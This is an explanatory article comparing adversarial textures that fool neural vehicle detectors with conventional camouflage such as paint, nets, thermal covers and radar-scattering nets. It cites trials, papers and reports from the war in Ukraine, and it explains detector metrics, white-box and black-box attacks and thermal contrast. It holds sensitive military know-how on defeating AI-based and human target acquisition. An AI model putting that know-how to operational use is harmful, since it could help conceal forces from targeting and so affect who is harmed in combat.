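# Adversarial vehicle textures and conventional military camouflage compared

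## What is being compared, and what counts as concealment?

Military camouflage is the practice of making soldiers, vehicles and positions hard to find. Conventional concealment for vehicles consists of nets, foliage, disruptive paint and measures that reduce the heat a vehicle gives off or the radar energy it returns. In recent years computer scientists have also developed the adversarial texture, a surface pattern computed in simulation that causes a vehicle-detecting neural network to miss the vehicle underneath. The two kinds of covering compete for the vehicle's outer surface, since a net thrown over an adversarial texture hides the texture as well.

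Comparing them is awkward because "hidden" means little until one says from whom.

### Three observers of one truck

Suppose a small attack drone approaches a truck. The drone carries a camera and a computer running a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, describes a Ukrainian company that fits drones with image recognition. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in a drone's wreckage, with readable object-recognition software on it. If a drone like that selects its own target, no person checks the picture, so a truck that the detector misses is hidden from the drone even if the truck's paint is garish.

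The second observer is an analyst with too much video to watch. Drones along Ukraine's front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. The ministry said in 2025 that its Avengers software could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in such streams, at 2.2 seconds per object. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a scenario in which software searches the sensor feeds and people review only what it flags. If the software misses the truck, nobody sees it, even though it might be obvious to anyone who looked at the right frame. The 70% figure implies that the software missed about three items in ten, whatever covered them. A texture has to be judged against that baseline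 rather than against a detector that finds everything.

The third observer is a soldier looking at the truck through binoculars, without any software. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, use two established measures for this case: the time people need to find the target, and conspicuity, the largest angle by which people can look away from the target and still tell it from the background. Good camouflage increases the search time and reduces the angle.

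### Detection, recognition and identification

Armies divide target acquisition into levels. The US Army report *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) defines detection as the point at which an observer decides that something may be of military interest and acts on it, for instance by zooming in or switching to another sensor. Classification sorts the object into a broad class, such as tracked or wheeled vehicle. Recognition separates a tank from a personnel carrier, and identification gives the model, such as an M1A2 or a T-80. Each level is harder than the one before. The older Johnson criteria, from 1958, estimate the probability that an observer will detect an object in the image from an optical system. Smith and Birch, of Sandia National Laboratories, caution that the original criteria do not accurately reflect current research,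 so ranges calculated from them may be inaccurate.

In computer vision, "detection" has a broader meaning than it does in the army. A network that returns a box labelled "tank" has done the army's detection, classification and recognition at once. When it returns no box, all three fail unless a person or a second sensor is watching independently, because a missing box does not hide the vehicle from a soldier with binoculars.

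A detector that finds a vehicle but mislabels it has failed less badly than one that misses it. In a desert trial by Zhang and colleagues, one detector often located an unpatterned Jeep but labelled it a building. An analyst who opened such a frame would have corrected the label at once, but a drone programmed to attack only vehicles might have flown on. Published success rates can combine the two failures. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) designed a texture for almost the whole body of a car and counted a success whenever the detector missed the car or reported it wrongly.

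### How a detector scores an image

Wang and colleagues optimised their texture against YOLOv3, part of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors. A YOLO network divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell in a single pass. In YOLOv3, each prediction contains the box's centre, width and height, a score for whether it contains any object, and probabilities for 80 classes, including "car". Software then removes duplicates and discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. A lower threshold catches more vehicles but raises more false alarms. A texture can therefore succeed even if the network still responds to the vehicle, as long as the confidence score falls below the threshold.

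Testing a detector requires a rule for when a box is correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. If the predicted box is the same size as the true box but shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is one half. Padilla, Netto and da Silva define the terms that follow from this rule in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*. A false negative is a real object without a correct box. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

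In an invented example of how these combine, ten photographs each show the same truck once, and a detector returns eight boxes, listed here in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Box covers | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | truck | 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.92 | truck | 0.81 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | truck | 0.84 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 |
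| 0.81 | a shed | 0 | no | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.74 | truck | 0.72 | yes | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 0.62 | truck | 0.66 | yes | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | part of the truck | 0.40 | no | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.31 | truck | 0.58 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The detector has found the truck in six photographs. The other four are false negatives, including the one where a box covers too little of the truck. Average precision (AP) turns the last two columns into one number. For each step up in recall, one takes the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or a higher one, multiplies it by the size of the step, and adds up the results:

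0.3 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.54

AP@0.5 is therefore 54 on a scale of 100. The "0.5" is the overlap a box needs to count as correct, not the confidence threshold.

Now suppose that a texture halves the confidence of every box on the truck, while the shed's box stays at 0.81. The shed's box moves to the top of the list, and AP@0.5 falls only from 54 to 49. But an operator who discards boxes below 0.5 confidence would find the plain truck in five photographs out of ten and the textured truck in none. A texture could also lower AP without hiding the truck, by provoking confident false boxes elsewhere in the picture.

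Comparing AP across papers also needs care because averaging methods differ. Padilla and colleagues obtain an AP of 26.8 with one common method and 24.6 with another from the same 24 boxes, and they note that papers often fail to state which method they used. Wang and colleagues report P@0.5, which looks like AP@0.5 but is the percentage of correct detections at that overlap.

### From single pictures to a whole flight

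AP measures detection across separate pictures, but a drone's camera may record 30 frames a second, and the detector may need to detect the vehicle in only one of them. Zhang and colleagues consider a case that favors the hider, in which an adversarial pattern succeeds in 99% of frames. If the errors are uncorrelated, the detector still reports the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. The chance of going unreported is then about 5% over ten seconds (0.99 to the power of 300) and roughly one in 70 million over a minute.

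The effect of a stray detection depends on the software that receives it. Video systems often add a tracker, which links boxes from frame to frame into a path. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of driverless cars, gives typical settings for video at 30 frames a second. The tracker begins to follow an object after six consecutive frames with a detection and drops it only after 60 consecutive frames without one. A vehicle that is already being tracked must therefore go undetected for two seconds before the tracker drops it. Even if concealment succeeds in 98% of frames, any given run of 60 frames has only about a 30% chance of passing without a detection.

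Those same settings favour a vehicle that was hidden from the start, because a vehicle detected in one frame out of a hundred will almost never be detected in six frames in a row. Zhang and colleagues, however, think a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from one detection every 3.3 seconds. Both views can be right for different trackers, and the vehicle's crew can't know which tracker is being used against them.

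This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so hits and misses probably come in runs. A texture might hide a truck throughout a drone's approach from the south but fail once the drone circles to the north. Results for each viewing angle and distance, where experimenters report them, are therefore more useful than an overall average.

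### What the designer knows about the detector

A texture's success also depends on how much its designer knew about the target system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameter values.

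An army can rarely submit test pictures to an enemy's drone, so the practical black-box method is to optimise a texture against a substitute detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Wang and colleagues tested whether a texture they had optimised on YOLOv3 transferred to four other detectors.

White-box access is more plausible in war than it may sound. The software in the wreck that Katola describes was unencrypted. A designer who recovered a complete trained network from a crashed drone would have white-box access to that version, at least until the next update.

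### The sensor bands

A vehicle's signature is whatever it gives off or reflects that sets it apart from its background, and it differs from one part of the spectrum to another. Six sensor bands matter here:

- **Visible:** reflected light that the eye and ordinary cameras pick up.
- **Near infrared:** reflected light just beyond red, which many night-vision devices use.
- **Short-wave infrared:** mostly reflected light again, at longer wavelengths.
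- **Mid-wave infrared:** emitted heat, with hot parts such as exhausts standing out.
- **Long-wave infrared:** the heat that surfaces at everyday temperatures emit.
- **Radar:** radio waves that the sensor sends out and the vehicle reflects.

Synthetic aperture radar makes a picture by combining the echoes that a moving sensor collects. Zhang and colleagues explain that it works at night and through vegetation, and that man-made objects usually appear bright because they are smooth and full of right angles. A printed pattern of visible colours may not show up in such a picture.

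### Two different aims

Conventional concealment is meant to make a vehicle resemble its surroundings. Van der Burg and colleagues describe camouflage as the use of materials, colours or lighting to make an object less visible against its immediate surroundings. If a net does this in a given waveband, the benefit is much the same whether a person or a neural network is observing in that band, because lower contrast gives both less information.

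An adversarial texture has a narrower target, the detection network. Its designer searches for colours that disturb the features from which the network computes its scores, and the result need not resemble the vehicle's surroundings. The objective that Wang and colleagues optimised rewards failed detection and smooth transitions between neighbouring colours, but has no term for matching the background. According to NIST, such patterns may work because networks rely on features that do not match human perception. A person may therefore still see the vehicle clearly while the detector returns nothing. That is good enough against the self-targeting drone, and perhaps against the analyst behind the filter, but the texture could be worse than drab green paint against the soldier with binoculars.

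An adversarial texture may lower a detector's scores just by being unusual, because few vehicles in the training photographs looked like it. Bare factory paint is therefore too weak a baseline. Fairer baselines are camouflage or random patterns that nobody optimised against a detector, and the nets and paint that armies already own. The questions are how much concealment the optimisation adds over these, and whether that gain holds against another detector or a sensor in another band.

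## How do nets, paint and signature management hide a vehicle?

Conventional concealment works by reducing contrast. A parked truck may be darker, warmer and shinier than the grass around it and reflect far more radar energy, and each conventional measure reduces one or two of those differences. *ATTP 3-34.39/MCRP 3-17.6A* (2010), a US Army and Marine Corps manual on camouflage, tells commanders to work out which sensors the enemy has and counter those, because very few materials protect in every wavelength band. A note on an archived copy says a later manual has replaced it, but the physics it describes still holds.

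### Paint

Background-matching paint gives a vehicle roughly the colour and brightness of the terrain. Disruptive paint adds large patches of contrasting tone that run across edges and corners, so that some patches merge with the background and the rest do not form the shape of a truck. According to the 2010 manual, patterned vehicles blend in better than vehicles in a single drab colour. The pattern works best on a stationary vehicle, but it can also make it harder to choose an aim point on a moving one.

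A disruptive pattern works only when the observer is close enough to make out the patches. A person with normal eyesight can resolve about one arcminute, so a patch half a metre wide blurs into its neighbours at about 1.7 km, or 12 km through 7-power binoculars. Farther away, only the vehicle's average tone matters.

Fixed colours also fail when the background changes, which is why the manual prescribes no single pattern for all situations. *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt* (Seck, 2026) describes work on colour-changing material inspired by the Arctic fox, which is white in winter and brown in summer. Paint does little to hide shadow. The areas under a hull or inside a wheel arch stay darker than anything nearby, and in a desert a vehicle's shadow can be more conspicuous than the vehicle.

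### Imitating leaves in the near infrared

Two greens that look identical to the eye can reflect very different amounts of near-infrared light. *Hygroscopic Mg–Al LDHs composite microspheres for highly efficient hyperspectral camouflage* describes four features of a living leaf's reflectance. Reflectance has a small peak in the green at about 550 nanometres (nm), then climbs steeply between 680 and 780 nm, where chlorophyll stops absorbing. It stays high to about 1300 nm because the spongy tissue inside the leaf scatters light back. Water in the leaf causes dips at 1450 and 1940 nm. Ordinary green paint without the steep climb would look dark against bright foliage in a near-infrared image.

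Military paint therefore has to meet requirements for both colour and near-infrared reflectance. In the US specification *MIL-DTL-53039E*, the standard dark green, Green 383, must reflect at least 5.2 times as much near infrared as red, so a batch that reflects 7% of red light must reflect at least 36% of near infrared. Black may reflect no more than 15% of near infrared, and the matching brown must reflect between 8% and 20%. A vehicle painted in all three colours thus keeps a pattern of light and dark patches in the near infrared too.

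How well paint camouflages a vehicle depends on the thickness of the coat. *MIL-STD-171F*, a US standard for finishing metal, calls for at least 1.8 mils (0.046 mm) of Green 383. The usual topcoat of 0.8 to 1.2 mils provides only visual camouflage.

Freshly cut branches have the right spectrum, but their chlorophyll response fades as they wilt, and the manual warns that old foliage can alert the enemy. It recommends conifers, which keep the response longer, and cutting at night or in rain, when foliage wilts more slowly. Improvised sheets and tarpaulins are unlikely to have the response at all.

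Leaves are harder to match in short-wave infrared because they contain water. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional camouflage against VIS-NIR hyperspectral, MIR intensity, and MIR polarization imaging*, photographed a commercial camouflage cloth against vegetation with two hyperspectral cameras, which record a detailed spectrum for every pixel. Up to about 900 nm, their software classified the cloth's dark green areas as vegetation. Between 1000 and 2500 nm, it distinguished the whole cloth from the leaves. Their own coating, which contains a salt that holds water as a leaf does, was mostly classified as vegetation in both ranges.

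Camouflage that works in visible light may fail in the near infrared for ordinary subjects as well. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) measured contrast in a public set of 1,527 multispectral images of camouflaged objects. Median contrast was about twice as high in the near-infrared bands as in red, green and blue. The images showed general camouflaged objects rather than vehicles with specification paint, so the factor of two does not apply to a military truck.

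### Nets and foliage

A net can disguise the shape and shadow that paint leaves visible. Poles hold it away from the vehicle, so an observer sees the net's outline instead of a cab and a cargo bed. The net also shades windscreens and headlights, whose shine the manual compares to a beacon, and its cut or textured surface breaks up large flat areas. Crews then add branches to break up the net's own outline.

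That last step matters because a net stretched over poles also has straight edges and smooth curves, which are rare in a wood. According to *Equipment Description*, the current US net comes with poles that extend to 4.2 metres and have a built-in "shape disruptor" to make the draped net's shape less regular.

Nets also take time to use. US Marine Corps staff working to replace the older American net, the Lightweight Camouflage Screen System (LCSS), found that soldiers were leaving it unused because it was such a hassle to put up and take down. People were also visible through it in thermal sights. A net that hides a vehicle in visible light may do very little in a band where its threads are thin, warm or transparent.

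### Heat, emissivity and reflected sky

A thermal camera needs no daylight, because it measures infrared radiation that surfaces emit. Two properties determine how much a surface emits: its temperature and its emissivity, which is its emission as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. An opaque surface also reflects whatever share it does not absorb. The camera records the sum:

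apparent radiance = ε × (radiance of a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature) + (1 − ε) × (radiance arriving from the surroundings)

where ε is the emissivity. *Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage* (2018) uses the same relation in terms of the fourth power of temperature, since a perfect emitter gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴.

Perfect emitters at 310 K (37 °C) and 290 K (17 °C) give off 523.7 and 401.1 W/m². If a hull is at the higher temperature, its surroundings are at the lower one, and the ground behind it is close to a perfect emitter, the contrast between hull and ground is ε × (523.7 − 401.1), or ε × 122.6 W/m². The first two rows below apply this to ordinary paint and to a low-emissivity coating. The other rows change the surface temperature or what the surface reflects.

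| Outer surface | Emissivity | What it reflects | Contrast with the ground (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 K, ordinary paint | 0.95 | surroundings at 290 K | +116.5 |
| 310 K, low-emissivity coating | 0.6 | surroundings at 290 K | +73.6 |
| 295 K, insulating cover | 0.95 | surroundings at 290 K | +27.0 |
| 310 K, low-emissivity coating | 0.6 | sky equivalent to 250 K | +1.7 |
| 290 K, low-emissivity coating | 0.6 | sky equivalent to 250 K | −71.8 |

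These totals cover all wavelengths, and a real camera records only some of them, but the comparisons roughly hold. The coating removes a little over a third of the contrast. A camera set for a perfect emitter would read the painted hull as 309 K and the coated one as about 302 K, still 12 K above the ground. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues gave observers a hand-held thermal scope with a rated sensitivity of 0.02 K. The coating may reduce the range at which the hull stands out in such a scope, but it won't make the hull invisible.

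Cooling the outer surface reduces the contrast more. In the third row, insulation keeps most of the engine's heat from reaching the outside of the cover, and the contrast falls by three quarters without any special coating. The heat still has to escape, usually through the exhaust and the cooling air. The manual recommends baffles on exhausts and parking under foliage, where the gas cools and spreads as it rises. It also suggests pointing a tank's front toward the sensor's likely position so that the hull screens the engine compartment.

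The last two rows show the effect of reflected sky, which on a clear night can be much colder than the ground. In this example, the cold reflection from the upward-facing coated surface almost exactly cancels the hull's extra warmth. When the engine has been off for some hours and the hull has cooled to 290 K, the same coating makes it a cold patch, with about as much contrast as it had when warm under the first set of conditions. The laboratory study *Li4Ti5O12* (2019) found that its test material, when switched to a reflective state, reflected the temperature of its cold surroundings. Fixed thermal camouflage therefore works only at particular background temperatures, as *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024) points out. One way to address this is to use surfaces with adjustable emissivity. The graphene device in the 2018 study can vary between about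 0.3 and 0.8 under electrical control, but it is a laboratory sample rather than a vehicle cover.

Qin and colleagues report an emissivity of 0.7 for their coating and conclude that it can camouflage objects of up to 62 °C in 35 °C surroundings. By the relation above, that works only if the coating has almost no thermal radiation to reflect, as might be the case under a very cold sky. If it reflected 35 °C surroundings, a 62 °C surface would appear to a thermal camera to be about 55 °C.

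### Conflicts between the bands

A measure that helps in one band can hurt in another. A surface with low emissivity radiates less heat, so it may become hotter. *Colored Radiative Cooling* describes one way around this, using a material that emits strongly only where a distant camera won't detect it. The material emits weakly at 3 to 5 and 8 to 14 micrometres, where thermal cameras work, and strongly at 5 to 8 micrometres, where the air absorbs the radiation before it reaches the camera. *A visible-infrared compatible camouflage photonic crystal with enhanced emission in 5~8 μm* (2021) demonstrated a layered film of this type on a heating plate. Metal films also have low emissivity, but they reflect radar strongly, while a camouflage material should absorb it.

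Polarisation can reveal a surface that matches its background in a thermal image. Radiation that leaves a smooth surface at a shallow angle vibrates more in one direction than in others, while radiation from rough natural ground is only weakly polarised. Qin and colleagues put their coating and a smooth low-emissivity film over an 80 °C heater in a model vehicle. Both matched the cooler background in an ordinary thermal image, but the film stood out in the polarisation image because it lacked the coating's rough plastic top layer, which suppresses the effect. A different conducting layer could have lowered the coating's emissivity from 0.7 to 0.3, but it would have blocked some of the near infrared that has to reach the leaf-like pigment underneath.

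Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) flew three kinds of camera on a drone and state in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* that camouflage cannot eliminate reflectance, heat and polarisation cues all at once. Qin and colleagues' sample comes close to a counterexample, but only on a small scale and in a few chosen scenes. The heat cue was sometimes weak in the drone images. An infrared detector missed a metal tank, and Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the miss to the low emissivity of metals, about 0.05 to 0.3. At an emissivity of 0.2, the 310 K hull above would have a contrast of only 24.5 W/m².

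### The June 2001 field trial

*Camouflaging Vehicles Using Field Expedient Materials, Commercial Hardware Store Materials, Camouflage Nets* (Papa and Fahlsing, 2004), a paper in the proceedings of the NATO symposium SCI-145, is one of the few detailed public accounts of camouflaging real vehicles in the field. Photographs from Bosnia and Serbia had shown T-55 tanks under nets and slabs of rubber conveyor belt from local gravel pits. The crews claimed that the rubber suppressed the tanks' heat, and the US Army's night-vision laboratory wanted to test that claim.

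The team used an M2A2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, a wheeled LAV-25 armoured vehicle and a HMMWV, the light truck better known as the Humvee. Each appeared bare and with two levels of covering. The "field expedient" level used what a unit might have to hand: netting, wire and conveyor belt. The "depot level" version added materials from a maintenance depot or hardware shop:

- The Humvee had a double layer of aluminised bubble wrap under a net, with rubber over the wheel wells and grille.
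- The LAV-25 had rubber over its wheels and hot hubs, pieces of net, a cover for the exhaust muffler and an insulated wooden box over the engine's air intake.
- The Bradley had rubber wired to its surface, British solar covers on the turret and deck, and pieces of two kinds of US net.

Thermal imagers covering the mid-wave and long-wave infrared recorded from a small mountain above wooded country at night, in clear, dry weather at about 4 to 10 °C. The vehicles stopped at marked positions from 1 km to 8 km away according to the text, or 9 km according to the accompanying chart, usually one in the open and one against a tree line at each distance. Each vehicle stood still, drove to a second stake at 10 km/h and stopped again. It then turned round and repeated the run, because its two sides can differ greatly in heat.

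At 1 km the bare LAV-25 was easy to detect, and its hull and turret were distinguishable. The depot-level covering made the hull and turret hard to make out, but the exhaust still showed, and Papa and Fahlsing conclude that the exhaust defeated the attempt at thermal camouflage. The Bradley gave similar results. The covered Humvee did better. An observer could still find it in the imager's narrow field of view, but the search might have taken considerably longer. The rubber reduced the heat signature of tracks, tyres and wheel hubs. Papa and Fahlsing recommend that installers check their work with a thermal camera to find hot spots they missed.

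The trial supports the claim that cheap insulation reduces a vehicle's thermal signature, but it does not show by how much. The paper contains no detection rates or counts of what observers found. Its images come from one long-wave imager at ranges of 1 km or less, although the vehicles went out several times farther. The trial took place only at night, so it does not show how hours of sun affect the covers.

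### Trials with observers

The older test that the 2010 manual describes, a joint US programme completed in 1995, did count results. Attack aircraft flew against military targets before and after crews concealed them. Concealment greatly reduced the number of attacks on the correct target, particularly when the plan included decoys, and it helped in desert, temperate and subarctic terrain. But the manual gives no percentages, and the observers were aircrew rather than operators watching drone video.

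Vitoul and colleagues ran a newer trial at the Czech University of Defence. On a clear February day, 23 military students searched for six objects at distances of roughly 180 to 360 metres. The objects included two mortars, two dummy mortars and a light command vehicle under a camouflage net at the edge of a wood. Each student began with the naked eye, then chose among binoculars, a spotting scope, a thermal scope, a small drone and two other instruments, with up to three minutes for each. The detection rate was 92% with the naked eye, 78% with binoculars, 70% with the thermal scope and 65% with the drone. Observers with binoculars found the vehicle under its net.

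We cannot rank the sensors from those figures, because the students used the naked eye first and mostly chose the drone last, so experience with the scene and fatigue could also have affected the results. The paper's conclusions also list the thermal scope as one of the two most effective tools, although its table places the scope second from last. Vitoul and colleagues call the work a pilot and recommend repeating it in summer, when foliage would offer more cover.

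### Scattering and absorbing radar

A radar-scattering net reduces the strong echo from a vehicle's flat metal sides and right angles. In the Lightweight Camouflage Screen System (LCSS), stainless-steel fibres absorb part of the radar signal and scatter most of the rest, so little returns to the radar. This works only if the net covers the vehicle completely and hangs at least two feet (0.6 m) away from it. A net draped directly over a truck may look right but lose its effect on radar.

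Such nets also work over a limited frequency range. The older US specification from the NPFC (1989), a US Navy publications office, defines scattering types for 6 to 17, 6 to 35 and 6 to 94 gigahertz, or wavelengths from about 5 cm down to 3 mm. Radar with wavelengths longer than about 5 cm falls outside all three ranges. Radar-absorbing paint and panels work in selected bands and need no poles, but the manual describes them as expensive and not yet widely available. Imaging radar may pass through light foliage, but earth banks, masonry walls and dense foliage screen a vehicle from it.

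A scattering net would also block the radar or radio of the unit beneath it, so armies buy a second, radar-transparent kind for that equipment. Transmissions also reveal a unit's position. Gosselin-Malo (2024) reports in *France orders 3,000 camouflage nets for cloaking foxhole radio signals* that analysts consider detection through electromagnetic emissions a constant danger for Ukrainian forces.

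### Nets for several bands at once

The requirements for the Ultra-Lightweight Camouflage Net System (ULCANS) have grown since the 1990s. NPFC's *Ultralightweight Camouflage Net System (ULCANS)* (1996) set out types for helicopters as well as ground equipment. The US Army's *TM 5-1080-250-12&P*, the manual for the early ground version, lists visual, near-infrared and radar protection but does not mention heat. It estimates that a net will last for 112 set-ups and removals. The US Army's *Army netting modernized camo* (2018) announced a replacement for these 1990s nets, with three suppliers to compete in "sensor-defeat tests" around the world. The new version, ULCANS Increment I, adds short-wave infrared and thermal concealment and has a different pattern on each side.

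Fibrotex, an Israeli-founded company, won the production contract, worth up to $480 million over ten years according to Martin (2018). Mönch's *Multispectral camouflage system will mask US Army soldiers, vehicles and installations* quotes the company's US chief executive as saying that in Army tests its camouflage had repeatedly defeated all sensors known to operate on the battlefield. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Schmidt, 2024), an article from the Marine Corps' buying office, calls the net "virtually undetectable" and says that a small team can conceal a vehicle in under 30 minutes with sets weighing 35 to 40 pounds (16 to 18 kg). The Marines relied on the Army's test reports and did no tests of their own, so the two endorsements are not independent. Schmidt gives no range or detection rate to compare with other forms of concealment.

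ULCANS Increment I is for stationary vehicles. In 2020, the Army asked industry for a cover that could stay on a vehicle while it was driving. According to Janes (2020), the cover had to work in every band from ultraviolet to long-wave infrared, and against radar from 1 to 100 gigahertz. The requirements gave special attention to exhausts, hubs, engines and wheels, the same hot parts that had shown up in the 2001 trial.

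### Movement, tracks and dust

None of these coverings does much to hide a moving vehicle. Movement attracts the eye against a still background, and on dry ground it raises dust. The wheels, brakes and engine heat up, and the engine also makes noise. A moving-target radar detects the frequency shift that motion causes in an echo. The manual gives the radar's range against vehicles as 20 km. A scattering net weakens the echo but does not remove the frequency shift.

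A vehicle's tracks may lead straight to a well-made net. They change the texture of the ground and are clearly visible from the air, especially in snow or undisturbed desert. The remedies are mostly habits, such as keeping to existing roads, sweeping away the last stretch of track, moving in fog or at night, and leaving the engine off. By the manual's estimate, the naked eye can see vehicle lights at night from 20 km away.

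### Nets and thermal covers in Ukraine

Drones over Ukraine film the same ground day after day, so their operators have many chances to see a vehicle arrive. An operator who has followed a truck into a tree line already knows where it is, even if a net then hides it.

Saab, which makes the competing Barracuda nets, says that most drones in Ukraine carried only optical cameras at the start of the war but that thermal sensors are now more or less standard. It adds that many soldiers still have camouflage that works only in visible light, though Saab has an interest in selling the thermal kind. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes the record of thermal camouflage in Ukraine as "mixed fortunes, at best".

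The most specific reports concern soldiers rather than vehicles. Euromaidan Press (2025), a Ukrainian outlet, describes footage of Russian troops in thermal cloaks who were plainly visible to drones. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, said the contrast made the wearers easier to pick out. Some had also left their heads, arms or legs uncovered. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones*, a Russian field manual now tells soldiers to hang the cape outdoors in the shade before putting it on, so that it is not warmer than the landscape at night. As in the worked example, a cover hides heat only when its apparent temperature matches what lies behind it. The same rule applies to vehicle covers, but footage of infantry, selected by the side that was shooting at them, doesn't show how often vehicle covers fail.

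Many of the nets now on vehicles are meant to stop drones rather than hide the vehicle. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Vendors’ push to drone-proof vehicles with nets goes beyond Ukraine*, reports that netting and cages have proved effective at keeping drone-borne warheads from penetrating vehicle walls. Forces News reports that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, suggested keeping stocks of counter-drone nets. These barriers can protect a vehicle that the enemy has already found, so their success doesn't show that they make it harder to find.

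A commentary for RUSI describes Russia's move from massed armoured columns to small teams, some on motorcycles, that can survive under constant drone surveillance. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) describes how some Russian crews have painted their vehicles with vivid stripes instead of camouflage to confuse computer vision.

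## Do neural detectors still find conventionally camouflaged vehicles?

At close range, nets and branches make it harder for a neural detector to identify a vehicle's type, but they probably hide few vehicles from it completely. A detector trained only on bare vehicles scores about a third lower on camouflaged ones, and further training recovers part of that loss. Researchers know much less about small, distant vehicles seen from a drone, the view that matters most to the crew of a parked truck.

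### Branches, nets and multispectral covers in close photographs

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They further trained a version of GroundingDINO, a detector that is told in text which objects to look for, on 360 photographs of bare military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. For seven of the types, they also found photographs of camouflaged vehicles on the web: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral covers, which are designed to work in several sensor bands. They compared the detector's scores on these with its score on 190 images of the same seven types without camouflage.

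The researchers used mAP@50–95, which is stricter than AP@0.5. It averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower the score, and then averages over the vehicle types. The first row of the table is for the detector trained only on bare vehicles. For the other rows, they mixed altered photographs into the training set.

| Training images | Bare | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
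|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited with Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited with Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited with fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 50% edited with fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

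Each figure is the mean of three training runs, whose scores typically differed by two or three points and sometimes by more. The "all camouflage" score covers the pooled images, so it is not the average of the three columns to its right.

Foliage lowered the first detector's score by 32.5 points and netting lowered it by 26.2. Stein and colleagues attribute these drops to branches and nets covering parts of the vehicle and breaking up its silhouette, since detectors depend on edges and outlines. Multispectral covers lowered the score by only about 11 points, because they change the surface but leave the outline largely intact. This comparison is loose, since the researchers found multispectral images of only four of the seven types. The test also used ordinary photographs, which don't show whether a cover hides heat.

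The pictures with and without camouflage show different vehicles in different places, so some of the drop may come from the scenery or the camera angle. A cleaner test would be to photograph the same vehicle from the same spot before and after its crew put up the net.

### Finding a vehicle and naming it

The nets may have hidden very few vehicles, despite the 30-point drop. The pictures were mostly close-ups from ground level, and Stein and colleagues write that the vehicles generally stayed clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Six of the seven types have a hull, tracks, a turret and a barrel, and a net covers many of the details that distinguish a Leopard 2 from an M1A2.

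The score penalises that kind of confusion heavily. Suppose that ten pictures each show a Leopard 2 under a net, and that the detector draws an accurate box around all ten tanks but labels four of them M1A2. Recall for the Leopard 2 cannot exceed 0.6, so its AP cannot exceed 60, and the four wrong labels may also lower the M1A2's score. In the army's terms, the detector has detected all ten tanks but failed to identify four of them. A drone ordered to attack any armoured vehicle could have attacked all ten.

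Because mAP combines the two errors, the study doesn't show what share of the vehicles went undetected. It also provides little evidence about detection from the air. The researchers used software to draw boxes on their edited training images and discarded any box that covered less than 5% of the image. A vehicle seen from a distance may cover a few hundredths of one percent, which makes finding it at all the main difficulty.

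### Lost information and gaps in training

Camouflage can lower a detector's score by removing information from the image. If a net covers the wheels and blurs the turret's outline, fewer pixels distinguish the vehicle from the bushes. In the extreme case, the image is equally likely with or without a vehicle, and no detector can do better than guess, however long it has trained.

A detector's score can also fall when the image still contains plenty of information about the vehicle. The wheels may show under the edge of the camouflage net, but the detector may fail to use them because every vehicle in its training set was uncovered. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this problem a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training images and those the detector meets in use. An opponent can fix this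 weakness with further training, but needs a better view or another sensor to recover information that never reached the camera.

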